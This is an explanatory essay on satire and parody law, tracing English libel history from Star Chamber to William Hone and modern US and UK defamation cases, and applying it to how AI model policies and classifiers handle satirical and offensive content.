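# Satire Law and AI Model Policies on Offensive Content

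## What satire is accused of, and where AI models have to judge it

Satire is mockery that comments on a person, a group or a practice, often through exaggeration, irony or imitation. Its targets have taken satirists to court for centuries, and judges have had to decide which jokes the law protects and which are lies or abuse presented as jokes. Chatbots now write sketches and mock news stories on request, and online platforms use language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to read and produce it) to help decide which posts stay up. Companies that build these models write policies on what the models should produce, refuse or flag. Satire is a hard case for these policies because good satire often contains a falsehood, an insult or both.

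### Satire and parody

Suppose a website reports that Mayor Holt, of an invented town, has declared the potholes on Station Road a protected wetland. The writer of this satire does not expect readers to believe it; the point is that the mayor has not mended the road. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc* (1994), a copyright dispute over a rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the US Supreme Court quoted a dictionary definition of satire as a work "in which prevalent follies or vices are assailed with ridicule". *Artistic expression* (2025), a guide to the European Court of Human Rights' decisions by the court's registry, emphasizes satire's technique, which is to exaggerate and distort reality in order to provoke.

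Parody is the imitation of a recognisable work, voice or format for comic or critical effect. The pothole story also becomes a parody if it is written as a council press release, with crest and reference number. The American justices separated parody from satire because of copyright. A parody has to copy something of the original to work, whereas satire "can stand on its own two feet" and so needs a stronger justification for borrowing. In this American sense, a parody must comment, at least in part, on the work it copies. The EU's Court of Justice set a looser test in its 2014 Deckmyn judgment. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, a parody must evoke an existing work while differing noticeably from it, and must express humour or mockery. The looser definition suits AI policy better, because people who ask a chatbot for a mock press release usually want to ridicule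 something other than press releases. Imitation also carries a danger unrelated to copyright, since the closer the copy is, the more readers will mistake it for the real thing.

### The wrongs alleged against satirists

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that harms their reputation, though the details differ by country. A mock news item saying that Mayor Holt took £40,000 from a paving company could defame her if its tone is so serious that readers believe it. A statement of fact is a claim, explicit or implied, that someone could prove true or false. A value judgment is an opinion or insult that nobody could prove either way, so it isn't a statement of fact. The Digital Media Law Project's *What is a Defamatory Statement*, a guide to US law, treats calling Bill a short-tempered jerk as opinion. It treats "John stole $100 from the corner store last week"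 as a factual claim, even with "in my opinion" in front of it.

Anyone judging whether a text is true must first decide what it means. Courts do this by imagining how an ordinary reader, neither gullible nor suspicious, would understand it. Lawyers call this person the reasonable reader. The European Court of Human Rights calls its version the "average reader" and says explicitly that this reader is not the target of the joke. So Mayor Holt's own reading of the wetland story would not settle what it means.

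An insult expresses contempt and need not assert anything provable, as in "Mayor Holt is a toad in a chain of office." In US law, a merely offensive statement is not defamatory. But German criminal law makes insult an offence in its own right, punishable by up to a year in prison, or two years if the insult is public.

Harassment is conduct aimed at a particular person that a reasonable person would find seriously distressing, and it usually involves repetition. In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment. The Sentencing Council's *Harassment and stalking* explains that the behaviour must occur more than once but need not take the same form each time. If a man emails the whole office a new comic verse about a colleague's stammer every morning, the first may be only a cruel joke, but by the thirtieth the verses are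 part of a course of harassment, however funny they are.

A threat is a statement that the speaker means to do someone violence. A limerick that gives the mayor's home address and promises to "resurface" her on Friday night could be a threat or a bad joke about roads. The speaker's state of mind can also matter. Under a Supreme Court ruling described on the US Courts website, American prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take the words as a threat.

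Hatred of a group is the most serious charge against satire and the least clearly defined. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental body, adopted a recommendation on hate speech in 2022. Its leaflet on the recommendation, *Combat Hate Speech*, covers expression that would "incite, promote, spread or justify violence, hatred or discrimination" against people. The full definition, in slides from INACH (2022), a network that works against online hate, also includes expression that "denigrates" people for characteristics such as religion, nationality, disability or sexual orientation. A mock pest-control notice that lists an ethnic minority among the town's vermin clearly meets this definition, but read literally, the definition also covers a great many mild ethnic jokes. The recommendation addresses this by separating expression that is a matter for criminal law from expression that is a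 matter for civil or administrative law, and from expression that is offensive or harmful but calls for other responses.

### Where a model meets satire

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's own specification as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. Staff train and test models against the document, but it is mainly for employees, users and critics who want to know whether a given behaviour is a bug or a decision. Some of its instructions are boundaries that no user can override, while others are defaults that apply until somebody asks for something different. OpenAI's example of a default is its policy against abuse, since the model should generally comply if a user asks for a roast (a comic string of insults at the user's own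 expense).

That example is easy because the user is also the target of the jokes. If the user wants a roast of a colleague, the colleague has not agreed to it, and the model cannot find out whether the text will go into a leaving card or be used in a bullying campaign. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on the current interaction and rarely knows the user's situation, intent or plans for the text. A court can take evidence on all three.

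AI models handle satire in two kinds of task: writing it on request and judging text that somebody else wrote. In the second, the model acts as a classifier, a system that sorts content into categories such as allowed and not allowed. Developers once had to train a separate classifier for each task, but they can now give a general language model a written policy and a post, and ask it to classify the post under that policy.

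The wording of that policy affects the verdicts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gave language models definitions of hate speech that varied in detail. Adding a definition led models to miss fewer hateful posts in some tests and to wrongly flag fewer harmless posts in others, and the pattern depended on the model. Two clarifications that concern satire helped, namely that a statement can be offensive without being hateful and that irony or sarcasm can convey hate. The models are old by now, so the sizes of the effects mean little, but the policy is worth drafting with some care because a sentence or two can change the results.

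### Two ways to get it wrong

A model can mistakenly refuse to write satire or cause its removal. It can also write abuse that passes for satire, or let it through. A developer can always eliminate one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a model that refuses every joke about a living person won't defame anyone with a joke, but it will be useless to satirists.

A model that writes satire may add abuse nobody asked for. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) compares serious headlines with satirical ones written by older models. Stereotypes appeared in 8.5% of the serious headlines, 13.8% of GPT-4's satirical ones and 18.3% of ChatGPT-3.5's. Measured toxicity also rose for these two models, but not for Mistral-Instruct. The toxicity figures are less reliable, because the measure also marked more than four fifths of the serious headlines as toxic. For GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct,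 the headlines that human raters found funny were more often stereotyped and toxic than those they did not. A developer who trained a model only to be funnier could therefore unintentionally make it more offensive.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested a range of detection models, including OpenAI's since superseded GPT-5.1, on Twitter posts in several languages. It found that fully automatic moderation would either remove large amounts of harmless text or leave up much of the hate speech. Of the 0.5% of posts that scored highest for hate, 38% on average were merely offensive, meaning profane or aggressive but not aimed at a protected group. The models also had trouble with posts that quoted hateful language without endorsing it. Both problems could affect satire, which the study did not examine, because satirists swear and voice the views of the bigots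 they mock. The study suggests using the models to rank posts instead, so that human reviewers see the most likely violations first.

*FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a tool for detecting viral misinformation, with a "LOL score" for irony that can mark a text as uncertain. When other warning signs are also high, the tool cannot tell a joke from a falsehood. Satire and misinformation share emotional language, villains and claims that nobody could disprove. They differ in intent, which the paper concludes no classifier can recover from linguistic form alone. That is probably right, but a modern language model can also use background knowledge, such as the fact that mayors cannot turn potholes into wetlands. It still has no information about who posted the story, or to whom.

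Researchers measure the two errors with precision and recall. Suppose a classifier is given ten posts, three abusive and seven satirical, and flags four.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse (3 posts) | 2 | 1 |
| Satire (7 posts) | 2 | 5 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. Low precision means the classifier is removing satire, and low recall means it is missing abuse. Both measures also apply to the writing job if each refusal counts as a flag.

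The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.57 for abuse. For satire, five of the six posts that the classifier passed were satirical, and there were seven satirical posts to find, so precision is 5/6, recall is 5/7 and F1 is 0.77. Macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for the classes, here 0.67. It shows the difference between this classifier and one that never flags anything, even though both are right about seven posts out of ten. The second classifier has an F1 of zero for abuse, which lowers its macro F1 to 0.41.

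### Rules and standards

All of these measures depend on somebody first deciding which posts are abuse, and the law rarely lets them simply look up the answer. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, and a driver going 46 has broken it whatever the circumstances. A duty to take reasonable care is a standard, which takes judgment to apply. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a spill in a grocery store. The store owes reasonable care in the circumstances, and someone has to judge what that required because no law sets a fixed time, such as three minutes, for mopping up the spill.

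In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, for instance by listing the substances that a factory may not release into the water. If they instead set a standard that bans "hazardous substances", a court has to decide after the release which substances those are. The distinction is a matter of degree, since a partial list or a set of criteria gives some guidance in advance. Kaplow (1992) had argued earlier, in *Rules Versus Standards*, that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later.

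Most satire law consists of standards, with only a few fixed rules. American judges in a copyright case ask whether a parodic character "may reasonably be perceived". European judges allow satirists "a degree of exaggeration" without specifying how much. Under the Act, as reproduced in the legal database vLex, the man with the morning verses ought to know that he is harassing his colleague if "a reasonable person in possession of the same information" would think so. Among the fixed rules, nobody can defame the dead in most American jurisdictions, and harassment in English law requires at least two occasions, though counting them is easier than deciding whether they amount to harassment.

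A developer faces Kaplow's trade-off between rules and standards on an unusual scale. One document governs millions of conversations, which spreads the effort of drafting and favours detailed rules. But satirists keep inventing forms that no list covers, and OpenAI compares its specification to a constitution that needs case law because no text can cover every case. (Its "hard rules" are the ones users cannot override, whether the wording is vague or precise.) There is also usually nobody like a judge to apply a specification's standards, so the model has to make the judgment itself, within seconds, from the text in front of it.

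Free-speech guarantees mostly bind governments, not private developers. The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the duties under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights fall on States. A company that adopts a court's test for satire therefore does so by choice, and may pick whichever country's test it prefers.

Whether the courts' tests for satire can work for AI models is an open question. Judges made them for people who have evidence, argument and time, and a model has none of these. A developer would have to write the tests into a specification or a classifier's policy precisely enough that the model allows real satire and still catches abuse presented as satire.

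## Choosing whose reading counts: English libel law from 1605 to 1817

English courts argued for more than two centuries over who should decide what an ironic text means, and by what method. The decision passed from a panel of royal councillors to judges and then to juries, and satirists adjusted their writing each time. *Libel and Lampoon* (2022), Andrew Benjamin Bricker's history of satire in the English courts from 1670 to 1792, describes how writers found ways around libel law and how the courts then changed their procedures to catch them.

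### Two early rules

Star Chamber was a court of royal councillors and judges that sat without a jury. In 1605 it decided *De Libellis Famosis* ("of scandalous libels"), a case about verses mocking two archbishops of Canterbury, one of them dead. Lawyers still called it the leading case on libel 130 years later. The court punished libel as a crime because the victim or the victim's friends might take revenge and break the peace. Truth was therefore no defence. Egan, in work on Star Chamber libel, quotes William Hudson, a barrister who wrote the standard treatise on the court: "it is not the matter but the manner which is punishable". Hudson thought a true libel was even more likely than a false one to start a fight.

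A satirist could therefore commit the crime by mocking somebody, without telling a lie. But if the court punished the manner of the writing, a writer had good reason to borrow a respectable one, such as praise, a fable or Roman history.

In private lawsuits over spoken insults, judges in the ordinary courts took doubtful words *in mitiori sensu*, in their milder sense, so a plaintiff lost if the words could bear a harmless meaning. If someone said a man had the pox, the judges took it to mean smallpox, not syphilis. *Defamation Defined*, an American law review article, gives a 1607 case as the most ridiculous example. The defendant had said that a knight struck his cook with a cleaver and split the cook's head, so that one part lay on each shoulder. The court found no accusation of homicide, because the defendant had not said the cook died.

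The judges read like this partly because slander suits had become so common that they felt bound to discourage them, as Chief Justice Gibson of Pennsylvania explained in *Hays v. Brierly* (1835). The rule also left little room for a judge's personal opinion, since nobody had to find out how listeners had taken the words. Its weakness was that anyone who knew it could safely ruin a reputation by leaving out one element of the crime. The courts had long since dropped the rule when Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, objected that a man might "defame in one sense and defend in another", in a 1777 case that Judge Green of Tennessee cited in *Hays v. Hays* (1839). A content policy that consists of a list of banned words has the same weakness.

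### Irony, allegory and missing letters

Parliament abolished the court of Star Chamber in 1641, but the court's law of libel survived. *The Crimes of Seditious Libel and Seditious Speech* describes how Chief Justice John Holt adopted its precedents after the revolution of 1688. In 1695 Parliament let the licensing of books before publication lapse, so governments that disliked a satire now had to prosecute after it was published. The usual charge was seditious libel, the crime of bringing the state or its officers into contempt.

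Such a trial required proof of what the text meant. If a phrase was figurative or ambiguous, the prosecutor wrote an explanation, called an innuendo, into the charge, and the jury decided whether it was correct. Lawyers took this requirement to America. In *State v. Neese* (1818), Judge Seawell of North Carolina held that a plainly libellous text needed no explanation in the indictment, but he required one for allusion and irony, even if "the whole world" would read them the same way.

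Satirists took advantage of this. The London Review of Books' review of Thomas Keymer's *Poetics of the Pillory* describes their methods. They attacked Robert Walpole, the chief minister, under the name of Sejanus, a hated Roman official. They elaborately praised people for virtues those people lacked. They also removed letters from names, so that "Hanoverian" became "H – – – n", and the novelist Henry Fielding mocked the habit by printing "RT HNBL" for "right honourable". The principle came from the Roman teacher Quintilian, who advised that you could attack tyrants openly "as long as you can be understood differently". William Cookson, a former mayor of Leeds, failed to follow it in 1715. He compared George I to Nero but also named him, and spent the winter in Newgate prison.

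### Defoe and *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*

Daniel Defoe, later the author of *Robinson Crusoe*, was a Dissenter, a Protestant who worshipped outside the Church of England. At the end of 1702 he anonymously published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, written in the voice of a "foaming High Anglican zealot", as History Today's *Daniel Defoe Put in the Pillory* describes it. The speaker wants to banish anyone found at a Dissenting service and hang the preacher. He adds that people kill snakes and toads as a kindness to their neighbours. Defoe wanted to discredit the anti-Dissenter High Church party by taking its position to an extreme, but he copied the style of its pamphlets so closely that nothing in the wording marked his own as a joke.

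According to Actipedia's page on Defoe's pamphlet, several eminent High Churchmen endorsed it, though some of them may have been joking too. The Dissenters were not amused. This evidence is anecdotal. Researchers now count the readers who miss the irony in modern satire, but nobody did so for Defoe's pamphlet. Defoe thought enough people had missed it to need correcting, so he went into hiding and published *A Brief Explanation* to say that they had misunderstood him.

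That did not help him, and in February 1703 the House of Commons had the hangman burn the pamphlet. The Crown offered £50 for Defoe's discovery, a sum given in the title of *The Reformer reform'd*, a pamphlet about his arrest that May. He had planned to argue in court that leading High Churchmen had seriously said everything he had said in jest. Instead he was persuaded to admit he wrote the pamphlet and ask for mercy. The court fined him 200 marks (about £133) and sentenced him to three days in the pillory at the end of July and prison for as long as the queen pleased. *No Defense* (2020) uses the full court records to show that the case came before the justices at five Old Bailey sessions; historians had known of two.

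Because Defoe gave up his defence, no jury had to decide how a reasonable person would read the pamphlet. A jury's decision probably wouldn't have saved him, because satire can offend the people who run the court even when they understand it. The pamphlet called for the killing of peaceful subjects if read literally, and if read as irony it accused a powerful party with friends in the government of wanting to kill them.

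Defoe took the same risk again in 1713, with three pamphlets in the voice of a supporter of the exiled Stuart family, who argued that a Stuart king would be a fine thing and that shoes were an unnecessary luxury. The authorities arrested him for treason. He told Queen Anne that in "Ironicall Writeing" the author's intention is not what the text seems to say. He escaped punishment, though the London Review of Books attributes this to grovelling. His intention had counted as a reason for mercy, but this did not give other satirists a rule they could rely on.

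### How the courts learned to read irony

Dr Joseph Browne, a physician with a reputation as a quack, was prosecuted in 1706 for a poem of mock advice to William Cowper, the Lord Keeper. The poem begins "Be wise as Somerset, as Somer's brave", according to the library catalogue entry for *The country parson's honest advice to that judicious lawyer*. The line reads as a compliment to two noblemen unless the reader knows that Lord Somers was a lawyer and no soldier, in which case it is an insult. Browne denied writing the poem and then published his own interpretation of it in *A letter to the Right Honourable Mr. Secretary Harley*, which an opponent reprinted with an answer to every paragraph. The court fined him forty marks and sent him to the pillory. According to *1700–1740 Libels in Hieroglyphics*, a chapter of Keymer's book, the case "opened up the prosecution of ironic discourse".

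William Hawkins included the principle in his textbook of criminal law. He wrote that scandal in "a scoffing and ironical manner" is as much a libel as scandal in direct terms. One of his examples is a writer who recommends a man as a model of courage when everybody knows him to be "a great statesman, but no soldier". Hawkins almost certainly had Browne's poem in mind. He likewise wrote that one or two letters of a name were enough for a libel if the rest of the text made it plain who was meant.

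The judges also told jurors how to read. *Every Common Reader* (2025), a study of libel trials between about 1670 and 1730, argues that courts responded to the satirists' ambiguity with supposedly "objective" standards of interpretation. These standards limited how far a juror could go in finding an innocent meaning, and let the Crown avoid technical arguments about language. The imagined ordinary reader, a standard that now protects many satirists from people who take jokes literally, was used early on to help convict satirists.

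The 1735 trial of John Peter Zenger, a printer in colonial New York accused of seditious libel against the government, exposed the difficulty with this approach. According to Zenger's own account, *The Trial of John Peter Zenger*, the Attorney General read Hawkins's passage on irony aloud, and Zenger's lawyer, Andrew Hamilton, asked, "And what rule have you to know when I write ironically?" Hamilton asked why, if he called a man worthy and honest, anyone should conclude that he meant a knave. If the writer sincerely meant the praise, he argued, there was no irony and so no libel. The only rule he could find in the books was that words are ironical as people understand them.

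The Chief Justice agreed at once: "All words are libellous, or not, as they are understood." Hamilton replied that the jurors' understanding must then decide the question. The Chief Justice disagreed, saying the jury could find that Zenger had printed the papers and leave the court to decide whether they were libellous. Both men accepted the same test but expected opposite verdicts, because they disagreed about whose understanding counted. The jury acquitted Zenger. English courts did not accept Hamilton's view of the law, as the editor of a later English collection of trials pointed out.

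Once judges had learned to read irony and allegory, satirists had less to gain from using them. *Libel and Lampoon* traces a move into caricature and stage mimicry after the middle of the eighteenth century. Bricker makes the case for caricature at more length in an article, summarised on a law and literature blog in *Bricker on After the Golden Age* (2018). He argues that much satire moved into pictures, whereas literary historians used to say that it died out around 1750. Hawkins had said that a picture could also be a libel, but the courts had developed their methods of interpretation for ambiguous words, and there are none in a drawing of a minister with an enormous backside.

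### Judge or jury

English courts argued for decades over the question that had divided Hamilton and his Chief Justice. Lord Mansfield stated the judges' position most fully in 1770, at the trial of the printer Henry Woodfall, and repeated it in the 1780s. Jurors were to decide whether the defendant had published the text and whether the prosecutor's innuendoes were correct. If they answered yes to both, they had to convict, and the judges would decide afterwards whether a text with that meaning was a libel. So a jury could decide whether "the gamecock" meant the king, but not whether writing about him that way was a crime.

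Joseph Towers, in a 1764 essay reprinted in *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries* (2002), had already attacked this division as a device to make juries "insignificant". The lawyer Alexander Wedderburn argued in 1770 that a libel, like a chameleon, changes colour with the times and depends entirely on popular opinion, so the people were the right judges of it. Mansfield's critics also wanted more acquittals, and they expected juries to acquit more often than judges who sat under the authority of the Crown.

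Fox's Libel Act of 1792, named after the politician Charles James Fox, settled the matter in favour of juries. Phillips (2023) credits the barrister Thomas Erskine, who defended many accused publishers, with a key role in its passage. *Liberty's 'Terror'* (2022) quotes the Act as letting jurors "give a general verdict upon the whole matter", while the court "shall give their opinion". The Act let jurors judge what a text meant but did not tell them how to do so. The government also kept considerable influence, because it could pack the special juries that heard many libel cases with friendly members, and even a defendant who won might be ruined by the cost.

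Daniel Isaac Eaton's trial in February 1794 tested the new arrangement. His magazine had printed a fable about King Chaunticlere, a tyrannical gamecock with an ermine-spotted breast, whose owner beheads him. In the innuendo, the prosecutor identified the bird as George III. Eaton's barrister, John Gurney, asked why a "haughty and sanguinary tyrant" must mean the present mild and merciful king, and suggested that the Crown's lawyers had imagined the likeness. The jury acquitted Eaton. The defence worked because a prosecutor who insisted on the likeness had to imply that it was accurate, which made the grossest insults the hardest to prosecute. Modern courts also protect gross exaggeration, but they do so because nobody would take it for fact.

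### William Hone's three trials

In 1817 the government charged William Hone, a London bookseller, over three political parodies of Anglican texts: a catechism, a litany and a creed. It tried him separately for each, on 18, 19 and 20 December. The Anglican catechism was a set of questions and answers that children learned before confirmation. In Hone's version, a corrupt member of parliament gives his name as "Lick Spittle" and professes his faith in "George, the Regent Almighty, Maker of New Streets". Hone was imitating the prayer book to ridicule ministers and their hangers-on, but the government accused him of bringing Christianity into contempt.

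William Tegg's 1876 edition of *The Three Trials of William Hone* reprints the speech of the Attorney General, Sir Samuel Shepherd. He conceded that Hone had meant the catechism "in one sense, as a political squib", and told the jurors that they must decide whether it was a libel. He asked them to judge it by its effect on particular readers, and to consider whether they would give it to their children and, if not, whether they would give it to "the lower classes of society", who in his view could not cope with such topics. Hone had charged twopence a copy. In 1793 the prime minister, William Pitt, had reportedly declined to prosecute a radical philosopher because his book cost three guineas and the poor would never read it. When some of the public laughed at a line of the parody, Shepherd used the laughter as evidence against Hone, saying that he wasn't sorry to hear it because it "establishes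 the baneful tendency of the work".

Hone defended himself and brought so many books that they nearly covered the table. He argued mainly that respectable people had parodied scripture and liturgy for centuries without punishment. He later called one of the ministers behind the prosecution "my brother parodist". Justice Abbott presided on the first day and Lord Chief Justice Ellenborough on the other two. All three juries acquitted Hone, and his admirers raised more than £3,000 for him.

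The jurors gave no reasons, because a general verdict does not include them. They may have thought that the jokes were aimed at ministers rather than religion, or that it was unfair to punish Hone for what bishops had done before him. They may also have disliked the government. Without knowing which, a bookseller with a new parody to sell in 1818 could not predict whether the next jury would acquit. An AI model policy based only on how people would understand a text creates the same uncertainty unless it specifies which readers the model should imagine and requires the model to give its reasons.

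## Deciding whether a joke states a fact

Unlike William Hone's jurors, modern judges in satire cases usually have to explain how they read the text, because they often decide for themselves what a reader could have understood and publish their reasons. The main test American courts have settled on is whether a reasonable reader, taking the whole text in context, could think it states actual facts about the person who is suing. If not, the text is not defamatory, however false or disgusting it is.

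### How American courts built the test

In 1979 *Penthouse* printed a story about Charlene, a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming at the Miss America contest. In the story, she makes a man levitate by performing oral sex on him, imagines saving the world by doing the same for high officials, and performs the act on her coach in front of television cameras. Pring, the real Miss Wyoming of 1978, sued. A jury awarded her $26.5 million, the largest libel award at the time, according to KING-FM's *Miss Wyoming Wins Lawsuit Against Penthouse Magazine*.

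A federal appeals court cancelled the award in *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), which the legal database Midpage reproduces. The trial judge had asked the jurors whether the story was about Pring, but not whether anyone could have believed it. Instead of ordering a new trial, the appeals judges decided for themselves whether the passages could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". They held that nobody could believe in levitation by oral sex. The magazine's contents page listed the story as "Humor", but the judges said such labels do not decide the matter.

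Jerry Falwell, a nationally known preacher, had a similar complaint in 1983. *Hustler* magazine had printed a mock Campari advertisement in which he recalled that his "first time" was with his mother, drunk, in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously". The jurors found that nobody could reasonably take the parody for fact, so Falwell lost his libel claim, but they awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

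In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court overturned that award too. It held that public figures cannot recover for distress over such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Falwell had argued that the parody was too outrageous to deserve protection. The justices replied that outrageousness has "an inherent subjectiveness about it" and would let jurors punish whatever they disliked. Still, the split verdict shows that the jurors thought a text nobody would believe had done serious harm. A policy that tests only whether a joke states a fact will miss that harm, and the ruling doesn't settle what a private person could claim for it.

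*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) concerned a sports column rather than a joke. The columnist wrote that a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Supreme Court held that an opinion loses its protection if it implies a fact that could be proved false, such as that someone committed perjury. Exaggeration that nobody would take literally stayed protected. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013) that, under *Milkovich*, a court must ask whether readers could reasonably conclude that the words state or imply actual facts, whether those facts could be proved false, and whether they would damage the person's reputation.

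### Two fake news stories

Penthouse and Hustler had described events that were close to impossible. A satirical news report is harder to judge, because it imitates a form in which people expect facts.

In 1999 Darlene Whitten, a juvenile court judge in Texas, ordered the detention of a thirteen-year-old boy over a Halloween story in which he shoots a teacher and two classmates. He had written it for a school assignment and received full marks. The *Dallas Observer*, a weekly paper, responded with an invented report about a six-year-old, Cindy Bradley, jailed for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. In it, Whitten tells the girl that "it's time for us to stop treating kids like children". Bruce Isaacks, the district attorney, says he has considered trying her as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits".

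Whitten and Isaacks sued. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and three appeal judges agreed that a reasonable reader might believe the report. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the report appeared under the heading "News", used real officials' names and believable quotations, and was treated as true by a radio host and a student newspaper. The Vindicator's *High court* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, who was married to Whitten, said even lawyers, professors and journalists had believed it.

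The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004). It listed the clues that a careful reader would put together: the ankle shackles, the girl's reprimand for "sitting on her feet", a religious group with the acronym GOOF, and a six-year-old with views on Salinger. The court gave little weight to the "News" heading because the paper often ran opinion and satire in those pages. The test was how a reasonable person would read the article, and the court, quoting a California decision, said that such a person "is no dullard". It did not count readers who stopped after a few paragraphs as reasonable, and real people's mistakes did not decide the question.

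The Supreme Court called the lower court's wording of the test "largely correct" but reversed the result because the two courts disagreed about how clever the reasonable reader is. Anyone who copies the test into a policy should expect the same disagreement unless the policy also describes the reader.

The plaintiffs also argued that a satirist always knows the story is false, so on a literal reading of the actual malice standard, every satirist has actual malice. To avoid this result, the Texas court instead required a public official to show that the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that readers could reasonably take the story as fact. The writer, Rose Farley, testified that she and an editor had discussed whether to play a prank on readers or make the story outrageous enough to let them in on the joke, and had chosen the second. The Reporters Committee reported that the US Supreme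 Court declined to review the decision.

*Farah v. Esquire* extended the test. In May 2011, three weeks after Barack Obama released his full birth certificate, Joseph Farah published a book by Jerome Corsi claiming that Obama was not eligible to be president. The next day, *Esquire*'s politics blog announced that Farah was recalling and pulping all 200,000 copies. About ninety minutes later, the magazine added an update "for those who didn't figure it out yet", explaining that the post was satire. Farah and Corsi sued for more than $100 million, saying that customers had asked for refunds and bookshops had taken the book off their shelves.

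The court dismissed the suit. The test was whether a hypothetical reasonable reader could have believed the post "after time for reflection", regardless of how many actual readers did. The judges remarked that not everyone recognizes satire at once and gave Defoe's *Shortest Way with the Dissenters* as one example. They also thought the story itself showed that the post was satire, since Farah had promoted the book for weeks and was most unlikely to abandon it overnight. Farah had called the post a "poorly executed" parody on the day it appeared.

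Allowing for a pause for reflection favors satirists. It makes sense if the law is concerned with what readers end up believing, since a reader who works out the joke after a minute no longer thinks less of the victim. But a bookseller who acts on a headline doesn't take that minute, and the plaintiffs sought damages for what booksellers and customers had done.

### The cues, and which of them a model can see

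The courts relied on six kinds of evidence.

| Cue | Examples | Visible in the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Absurdity | Levitation; a six-year-old in shackles | Yes, with everyday knowledge |
| Tone | A publisher's "source" who swears freely; the acronym GOOF | Yes |
| Format | A shouting headline; a siren image borrowed from another news site | Partly, since pasted text loses its images and layout |
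| Venue | A blog with a record of satire; a newspaper's section headings | No |
| Readers' knowledge | Farah's public views; the arrest over the Halloween story | No |
| Later clarification | *Esquire*'s update; the *Observer*'s column a week later | No |

The courts gave these cues different weight. In *Pring*, absurdity was enough, and a model could reach the court's result from the words alone. In *Farah*, the court relied most on readers' knowledge. Without that knowledge, the *Esquire* post reads as a fairly ordinary report of a publisher withdrawing an embarrassing book, apart from some swearing and an unlikely book title about a moon-landing cover-up. A current language model probably knows about the dispute over Obama's birth certificate, but it is much less likely to know about a row at last week's town council meeting, which is the kind of event local satirists would mostly write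 about.

A later clarification is a different sort of evidence, because readers of the original had not seen it. The D.C. Circuit refused to hold *Esquire*'s clarification against it, reasoning that a publisher should not suffer for issuing one. The Texas court treated the *Observer*'s clarification as a sign that the paper had not meant to deceive anyone. Neither court used the clarification to decide how a reader would have understood the original.

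The test also needs some adjustment when a chatbot writes the satire, because the first reader is the user, who asked for a spoof and knows that it is one. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) describes an American case in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement. The judge dismissed the claim because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. If a policy likewise considered only the person who typed the request, a chatbot could write any falsehood that the user called a joke. It makes more sense to imagine a reader to whom the user might send the text without the request that produced it.

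### England and Australia

English courts also ask how a reasonable reader would understand the text, but they say more about how that reader reads. In 1995 two actors from the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* brought a case to the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country. The *News of the World* had printed pictures of their faces on the bodies of a couple in pornographic poses, under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" The article below explained that a computer game had used their faces without their consent. The actors accepted that the article was harmless when read as a whole, but argued that many people look only at headlines and pictures.

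*Libel cannot be based on just the headlines* (Tan, 1995) reports that the judges rejected the argument. English libel law gives a publication a single meaning, the one that an ordinary, fair-minded person would take from the whole of it, and neither side may normally call witnesses to say how they understood it. Lord Bridge said that people who read only the headline and looked at the pictures were hardly reasonable readers. Lord Nicholls agreed with the result but warned: "Those who print defamatory headlines are playing with fire" (quoted in the case summary *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*). An ordinary reader might miss a correction far down the article, especially on another page. The article was not satire, but the warning applies well to a mock news story whose first obvious joke comes late in the text.

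The High Court considered a spoof in *Elton John v Guardian News & Media Ltd* (2008). *The Guardian* printed a fake diary in which the singer describes his annual charity ball. He lists the evening's costs, then says that "the leftovers go to my foundation". In fact, sponsors covered the costs, and the proceeds of tickets, auctions and pledges went to the charity. John argued that the piece accused him of knowingly letting costs consume most of the money. Mr Justice Tugendhat held that no reasonable reader of the paper's Weekend section could take it that way. He reasoned that if the paper had been exposing a fraud, readers would have expected it to do so explicitly, without humour and on the news pages.

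English procedure contributed to this result. A claimant has to state the meaning he complains of, and John had chosen a very serious one. The judge left him free to propose another. The judge also thought, provisionally, that the diary could be read as criticizing how John promoted the ball, and the newspaper was ready to defend that criticism as fair comment. The judgment does not record John adopting a milder meaning, and the Court of Appeal refused to hear his appeal, according to 5RB's *Elton John refused leave to appeal*.

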